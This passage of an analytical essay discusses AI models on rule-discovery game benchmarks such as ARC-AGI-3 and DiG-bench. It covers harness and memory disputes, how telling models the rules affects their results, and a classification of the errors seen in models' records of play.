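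OpenAI replies that any benchmark score depends on the settings, prompts and harness as well as the model, and that a generic harness is itself a choice. OpenAI trained its models to keep their private reasoning in the conversation, and its products, ChatGPT and Codex, work that way. A test that deletes the reasoning therefore measures the model under conditions its users rarely encounter. OpenAI recommends comparing models with settings that match real use.

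There was also a question of equal treatment. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* describes the sticking point as whether ARC Prize had tested Sol through an older type of interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already offered. In response, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet ruled out harnesses that are "custom-made to solve the benchmark" or contain knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings that any customer can switch on and that were not developed for these games. He acknowledged that companies might then use different settings, which he considered acceptable as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported.

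OpenAI has the stronger argument if the question is whether a model can learn unknown rules and an unknown goal. The people who set the human baseline remembered their thoughts from one move to the next, so the comparison is fairer when the model can too. A minimal interface also favours models that think in their replies over models that think in private. But the Standard harness is useful for measuring whether a model can tell what is worth writing down. The models differ a lot in this ability. Without the adapter, Gemini 4 Argon loses 48 points, GPT-6.2 Astra loses 30 and Fable 5.2 loses 16.

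ARC Prize now publishes both scores with labels, which settles most of the practical dispute, though not what to call the result. TNW argues that the 99.9 per cent score belongs to an assembled system rather than the model on sale. That is fair as a warning about headlines, but TNW also notes that the adapter uses documented features that any developer can call.

### A log that the agent can search

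A harness can keep the agent's full history instead of summarising it. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness for long tasks of many kinds that gives the agent a complete record of what it saw and did, which the agent can search by writing code. A detail that seemed irrelevant at first is still there when a new hypothesis makes it relevant, but the agent has to think of looking for it.

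PRO-LONG scored up to 97.4 per cent on the public games and used significantly fewer tokens than the strongest earlier harness with each model. Although its prompt is minimal, the agents often wrote code that modelled the game's rules and searched for plans. When ARC Prize ran Astra in PRO-LONG on tu93, a maze game with guards, the model first wrote a program to find routes. It later added programs for combat, for moving patrols, and for comparing its predictions with what it observed. ARC Prize points out that its human testers had no such tools, so these results measure the model and its software together.

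Fox and colleagues also tested PRO-LONG on NetHack, a long dungeon game whose layout changes every time. It scored 25.7 per cent in a single episode, above the best earlier published run but far below its score on the ARC-AGI-3 games. Unknown rules can't explain the low score, because players have documented NetHack in detail for decades. A long game with a lot of chance in it is still difficult even with a complete memory.

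With more memory, from retained reasoning and compaction, GPT-5.6 Sol still scored only 38.3 on the public games. It has scored above 90 with harnesses that have it write and check a program that models the game. Zeng and colleagues report 95.35 for one of these harnesses, Schema. That score slightly overstates performance on a single attempt, because they ran every game once, reran those that scored below 80 at a higher reasoning setting, and kept the better result.

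Written records also help smaller models. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry for the 2026 ARC Prize competition, in which programs run without internet access on limited hardware. The agent tests its guesses with short batches of actions and keeps files of confirmed rules, ruled-out hypotheses and useful scripts. These files remain when its context fills up and it starts again, and they work as a rough belief about the rules. The ruled-out hypotheses matter as much as the confirmed rules, since without them the agent could test the same wrong idea twice. The system runs on a single graphics card and scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard. Tufa Labs won the competition with 72.56 per cent on the private leaderboard.

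### What a perfect score covers

A score of 100 per cent means that a model finished every level with about as few actions as the human baseline, or fewer. GPT-6 Astra, at maximum effort with the adapter, used 51.7 per cent fewer actions per level than the baseline on average. ARC Prize found that once a frontier model understands how a game works, it generally plays within the human range. It had expected machines to remain less efficient than people even after they could finish the games. Blind search can't produce such scores, so the models must have learned the rules and the goals from very little experience, in games they had not seen, with a signal only at the end of a level. AI systems can now do dual discovery for this class of problem.

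The class is narrow, however. ARC Prize describes the benchmark as having "a tightly bounded scope and format", with deterministic rules and closed-ended goals. An agent learns more from each observation when the rules are deterministic, because a key that moves a piece left once will do so again in the same state. The goals are fixed, and designers chose them so that people could work them out. The count of completed levels goes up every time a player wins a level, and only then. A perfect score is therefore no evidence about environments where the agent can't see its reward, where the reward signal may be false, or where the goal is in the mind of a person who may not be sure of it.

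It is less clear how far the skill extends to other games. Companies have been able to study the ARC-AGI-3 format since March, and some may have trained models on similar games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports a test of this possibility on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 by far less there than on ARC-AGI-3. It output the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before its first move, but did worse than the older model on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

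Ning considers this pattern consistent with training on data from the genre, though the test can't show what data Anthropic used. Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, replied that one unusual game could be an isolated setback, and that Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games while trailing it badly overall. Ning later agreed that Opus 5 had improved across Witness as a whole. A model that recognises the rules before it acts has discovered less than its score suggests, although prior knowledge of how such games usually work is a legitimate advantage that people also have.

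Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long argued that AI systems need explicit models of the world, welcomed the evidence that Astra builds them. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), he says the key question is how robust that ability is, and he expects it to be best where someone can check the answers. ARC Prize doesn't claim that the result amounts to general intelligence. Its next benchmark, planned for early 2027, will be about inventing new ideas.

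### Giving a model the rules

Scores with everything hidden can't show how much of the difficulty lies in discovering what a game requires, because a model may know this exactly and still plan badly. *DiG-bench*, which Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues released in August 2026, includes a test that separates discovery from planning.

The benchmark consists of 70 text-based games. The player sees a short string, usually on one line, and answers with a single character. The player isn't told the rules or the winning conditions, and in some games several states produce the same string, so the player can't tell them apart from the string alone. Each level has a step limit, but using more steps within it doesn't lower the score. Many games also have a creative mode, where the player can experiment without using up steps.

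The rules are stranger than those of most ARC-AGI-3 games. In one game, lilies grow only on the graves of roses. In another, the bridge the player needs to cross a barrier is too short. One player went into creative mode and found that standing on a certain symbol triples the bridge's length. By then it was too late to win the level, so the player let the remaining steps run out and used the discovery on the next attempt.

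Claude Opus 5 won 50 of the 70 games, more than any other model tested on all of them. The weakest model won one. At least one person won each game on the first attempt, but the researchers had looked for keen puzzle solvers, and some of them played for more than an hour.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, an older model, won 18 games. The researchers then gave it a short description of each game's rules, with no advice on strategy, and it won 69. It also almost stopped using creative mode. On the one game it still lost, it completed seven of the eight levels, up from two without the rules. So in 51 games, the model could carry out a winning plan and failed only because it hadn't worked out the rules. Most model-game pairs had a single run, but a difference of this size is unlikely to be luck.

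The description contained both the dynamics and the winning condition, so the test can't show which of them the model had been missing. In a level that ends when the lilies bloom, for example, a player could fail because it doesn't know how lilies grow or because it doesn't know that they matter. Two more sets of runs, one with only the dynamics and one with only the winning condition, would separate these cases. The games and descriptions already exist, so the experiment would take fairly little work.

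*DiG-bench* is also relevant to the argument about memory. Its basic harness preserves a model's reasoning where the provider allows it, and it cut off the oldest steps in only 6.1 per cent of runs. With that in place, more elaborate software didn't help. On the two hardest tiers, Gemini 3.1 Pro did no better in PRO-LONG than in the basic harness, and Kimi K3 gained nothing from its maker's coding tool. Prime Agent, a product that had scored 95.5 per cent on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, did no better than Opus 5 in the basic harness. Code that searches a log or parses a grid is less useful when the whole game fits in the model's context and each observation is a few characters long, and the model still needs a good idea about what to try.

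The researchers also translated five public ARC-AGI-3 games into their text format. Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level of all five, in about as many steps as people took. This suggests that much of the trouble models had with the original versions came from reading large grids and keeping track of a long history. However, the translation changed several things at once, and turning a picture into a short string may itself reveal which parts of the picture matter.

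### Training with and without the rules

Telling a model the rules can also affect what it learns in training. In *Gym-V*, Meng, Du and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on four games shown as images. The prompt included the rules in one set of runs and omitted them in another.

In Sokoban, the model improved steadily with the rules but hardly at all without them. A box pushed into a corner stays there, so an attempt can be lost long before it ends, and the model gets little indication of which push was the mistake. The rules also helped in Frozen Lake and in 2048, a game of sliding and merging numbered tiles. The model earned more reward without the rules only in Minesweeper. Meng and colleagues suggest that the numbers on the uncovered cells give it enough feedback to learn quickly, and that the rules may have distracted it or made it too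 cautious.

Rules therefore seem to matter most when the environment gives little feedback along the way, which is also true of ARC-AGI-3. But this experiment is a weaker test of discovery than DiG-bench, because the model had probably read about the games already and it could play each one many times. Wang, Wu and Xu's experiment on three of these games has the same weaknesses.

A companion experiment varied how much history the model received. With only the current image, the model barely improved at Sokoban, but it learned effectively when it also received the last two or four moves. The image shows the entire board, so a player who knew the rules and could read the image perfectly would need no history. The earlier moves must therefore have helped the model infer either what its actions do or what the image shows.

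## What records of play show about wrong rules and wrong goals

Unlike a low score, a record of a model's moves and written reasoning can sometimes show whether the model misunderstood the rules of a game, misunderstood its goal, or understood both but planned badly. In May 2026, ARC Prize analysed 160 such records from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which both scored below 1 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, and found three recurring kinds of failure. Records of GPT-6 Astra from September look very different, though they show more about how it handled rules than about how it worked out goals.

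### How ARC Prize compared reasoning with a correct strategy

The study covered every run by the two models on the public games. ARC Prize wrote a correct strategy for each game and had coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, compare the models' reasoning with it step by step. It then looked for patterns across each model's games and compared the two models. Finally, a person checked the findings.

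The analysts had a written strategy to compare against, so they could spot correct ideas that a model later abandoned. At step 23 of cn04, for example, Opus found the right interaction, which was to rotate a piece and then place it. But it had the wrong goal of making whole shapes overlap, and by step 60 it was following meaningless signs of progress in the top row. It scored 0 on the game, and the score alone doesn't show that it had found the right interaction.

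### Known controls and borrowed goals

In the most common failure, a model learned what an action did but did not use it. In cd82, the player has a container of paint and must reproduce a target picture, shown in the top left corner, by turning the container the right way and dipping it. Opus had learned by step 4 that the third key rotates the container, and by step 6 it had observed the fifth key pour or dip paint. It never combined the two into a plan to copy the picture, and it scored 0.

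Opus was right about both controls but did not work out what to use them for. ARC Prize calls this failure "true local effect, false world model", which sounds like a mistake about the dynamics. ARC Prize's example of the reasoning it wanted contains a rule (rotation controls which side gets a new value), a goal (the object should match the target) and a plan (rotate before acting). A model missing any of these will fail, and its moves may look much the same whichever is missing.

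The models also mistook the games for ones they already knew, including Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban and Pong. In ls20, the player has to make a key match the figure on the goal, but GPT-5.5 suggested that the game might be "more like 'Breakout,' with bricks at the top and a paddle". In Breakout, an arcade game, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks, so this guess was wrong about both the rules and the goal of ls20.

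The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* quotes this passage and concludes that the assumption ended any chance of progress, but one tentative sentence doesn't support so strong a conclusion. People who thought aloud while playing these games also compared them to familiar ones, mostly to get ideas to test. ARC Prize criticizes the models for letting such comparisons determine their actions. That is especially risky here because the ARC Prize Foundation required every game to be new relative to existing video games. A familiar game may suggest one useful mechanic, but it is very unlikely to match in full.

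### Winning with a false rule

*Tycho* (2026), a paper on a later agent for these games, describes the goal of ka59 as placing coloured pieces into matching sockets. Opus won the first level in 37 actions while working from the false rule that a click teleports the character it controls. ARC Prize mentions a second character that the player can switch to, so a click probably transfers control from one character to the other, which could easily look like a jump.

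The first level was easy enough that a plan based on the false rule still worked. The second level requires the player to match shapes and push things. Opus's belief changed to "click each target to fill it", and Opus never recovered during that run.

The end of the first level confirmed that Opus had reached a winning state, but not that its reason for acting as it did was correct. Suppose a player gives a probability of 0.3 to "clicks teleport", 0.1 to "clicks switch characters" and 0.6 to "clicks are useless". The player's plan has a 0.9 chance of winning if either of the first two rules is true and a 0.05 chance if clicks are useless. After a win, Bayes' rule gives these probabilities:

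| Rule | Before the win | After the win | After a failed click on level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks teleport | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| Clicks switch characters | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.61 |
| Clicks are useless | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.20 |

The player is right to become more confident in teleporting, because the win has made it much less likely that clicks are useless. But teleporting is still exactly three times as probable as switching, since both rules predicted the win equally well.

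The last column covers the case where the player clicks on a target on the second level and the character doesn't move there. This has a probability of 0.1 if clicks teleport and 0.95 under either of the other rules. One such failure makes switching the most probable rule. So it was reasonable for Opus to try its rule again on the second level, but keeping it after it had stopped working was a serious mistake. A player who had never thought of switching would be worse off, because the same evidence would leave it almost evenly divided between two wrong rules.

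Opus wasn't the only model to make this mistake. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes an agent that won the first level of wa30 with a theory of "pushable boxes" and failed the second by relying on the same theory. At each new level, an agent has to decide which of its beliefs apply throughout the game and which were true only of the previous level. According to the paper, the winning condition can also change between levels, so even a correct goal may not carry over.

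An agent can recover if it keeps track of what its evidence has and hasn't settled. While modelling a game in which plates move gates, *OPINE-World* first assumed that a gate stays where the first press puts it. Levels 2 and 3 fitted both this rule and one in which each press moves the gate back or forth, because the record of those levels contained no second press that could distinguish them. In level 5, a second press moved the gate back. The system changed the rule and noted why the earlier levels had fitted both versions. Sensi, by contrast, had no way to turn an established "fact" back into a guess.

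### Sorting the errors

ARC Prize's categories describe how a model went wrong, but they don't separate errors about the dynamics from errors about the goal, the two unknowns in dual discovery. The published examples can be regrouped into false beliefs about what actions do (dynamics), false beliefs about what wins (goal), and failures to turn correct beliefs into a plan (connection). Two of the examples come from ar25, where objects move as mirror images of each other and, from the second level, the player can also move the mirror's axis. The dc22 example comes from ARC Prize's June notes on a newer model, Opus 4.8.

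| Game | Model | What went wrong | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ka59 | Opus 4.7 | Believed that clicks teleport a character, then that they fill targets | Dynamics |
| cn04 | Opus 4.7 | Tried to overlap whole shapes and followed false signs of progress | Goal |
| ka59 | GPT-5.5 | Identified both targets and the second character but never committed to this reading | Connection |
| ar25 | GPT-5.5 | Named the mirror effect but kept comparing the game to others | Connection |
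| cd82 | Opus 4.7 | Knew both controls but never set out to copy the picture | Goal or connection |
| ls20 | GPT-5.5 | Interpreted the game as Breakout | Dynamics and goal |
| ar25 | Opus 4.7 | Discovered the movable axis, then decided it had to punch holes and flip something | Dynamics or goal |
| dc22 | Opus 4.8 | Spent about 490 actions on level 4 on five contradictory theories | Dynamics or goal |

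Even the clearer assignments are somewhat uncertain. In ka59, "click each target to fill it" combines a false rule with a roughly correct goal, but Opus may also have missed that each shape belongs in a particular place. In cd82, Opus may not have realised that the picture was a target, or it may have realised this but not worked out how to copy it. ARC Prize's description fits both explanations. Telling Opus to copy the picture and running the game again would help to decide between them.

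The dc22 case is ambiguous. ARC Prize summarizes it as Opus 4.8 winning the first three levels and then committing to a wrong sub-goal, but the details it gives are about theories of the mechanics. For example, an agent that wrongly believes it has to open a certain gate may be mistaken about what the gate does or about whether it needs to go through.

Researchers also have fewer chances to observe errors about the goal. *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?* (2026), which measures how quickly agents learn the mechanics of these games, treats the winning condition as one more mechanic but leaves it out of the evaluation because it takes effect only once per level, too rarely to measure how an agent learns it. Twin's errors about the goal were easier to count because its program had to predict before every action whether the next frame would be a win.

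### Astra's notes and programs

By July, models were describing the games more precisely. ARC Prize found that Claude Opus 5 translated games into algebraic notation and wrote equations for reflections, which The Decoder reports no earlier model had done. ARC Prize saw similar behaviour in GPT-6 Astra in September and considered its notes unusually precise and dense.

In s5i5, the player can lengthen, shorten and rotate coloured mechanisms. Astra wrote a three-step plan for this game in one note, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 are colours. Another note listed the coordinates of the control for each operation. With these notes, Astra could work out which click would produce the change it wanted. In cd82, Opus 4.7 knew what the keys did but never connected them to the changes it wanted.

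In the PRO-LONG harness, where Astra could also run code, it built a set of tools for each game. The tools for the maze game tu93 included the program that compared its predictions with what it observed. A check like this can expose a false rule even on a level the agent goes on to win. If Opus 4.7 had predicted the whole screen after each click in ka59, a click that switched characters would probably have left something where, under the teleporting rule, it shouldn't be.

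Claude Fable 5 has done the same as Astra. *PRO-LONG* shows it replaying its recorded moves through its own simulation of s5i5, finding where the predictions differed from the record, and revising a rule. An agent in this harness can also search its log for the moments when the score changed, to see which actions mattered most. This helps it form a hypothesis about why it won, which it still has to test.

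The examples ARC Prize published from Astra's notes record positions, controls, plans and the state of mechanisms. None includes a guess about the winning condition or a reason for rejecting one. Astra must have worked out the goals, since it finished nearly every game with the Provider Adapter, but these examples don't show how. They are much better evidence that it could represent and check the dynamics.

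### How much the records can prove

The May study helps identify possible causes of failure, but it can't show how common each one was. ARC Prize calls the failure in cd82 the dominant pattern without giving a count, and it chose which examples to publish. The coding agents had a correct strategy and instructions to look for failures, so they were likely to find some in any unsuccessful run. ARC Prize doesn't report how often the agents' conclusions failed the human check.

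ARC Prize's accounts of one game also conflict. In May, it wrote that Opus 4.7 identified the mirrored movement in ar25 by step 4 and then won the first level. In June, it wrote that the same model needed 136 actions to get through that level by brute force and "never verbalized the rule". The two accounts may describe different runs, because the 160 records cover two models on 25 games, or about three records per model for each game. If they describe the same run, the analysts disagreed about whether the model understood the rule.

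Another weakness of the evidence on GPT-5.5 is that the reasoning ARC Prize analysed comes from different runs than the official score. The score comes from the default tests, in which the model returned no reasoning, so ARC Prize analysed runs in a separate mode that prompted it to describe how it interpreted the game and what it would try next. This repeated prompting may have led the model to make more comparisons to Tetris or Pong than it would have otherwise.

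Lost memory could also explain some of the failures. OpenAI at first saw similar confusion in attempts by its later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but concluded that much of it came from the harness, which kept too little of the model's reasoning and past moves. ARC Prize had contrasted Opus 4.7, which settled on confident but wrong theories, with GPT-5.5, which had trouble settling on any. A model that forgets its conclusions after each move would also seem unable to settle on a theory.

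Nobody has tested this explanation on the runs from May. It could explain why GPT-5.5 named the mirror effect in ar25 and then went back to considering Frogger and the Tower of Hanoi. It does less to explain why Opus kept a false rule from one level to the next in ka59, although if the model lost the observations behind that rule, the mistake would be harder to correct. Sol still scored only 38.3 per cent with better memory, so the harness can't have been the whole problem.

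The models, prompts and tools all changed between May and September, so comparing the records from those months doesn't show that better notes caused Astra's success. All the named examples also come from the easier public games. Astra's most successful runs are the hardest to explain because the Provider Adapter hides the reasoning it carries forward.
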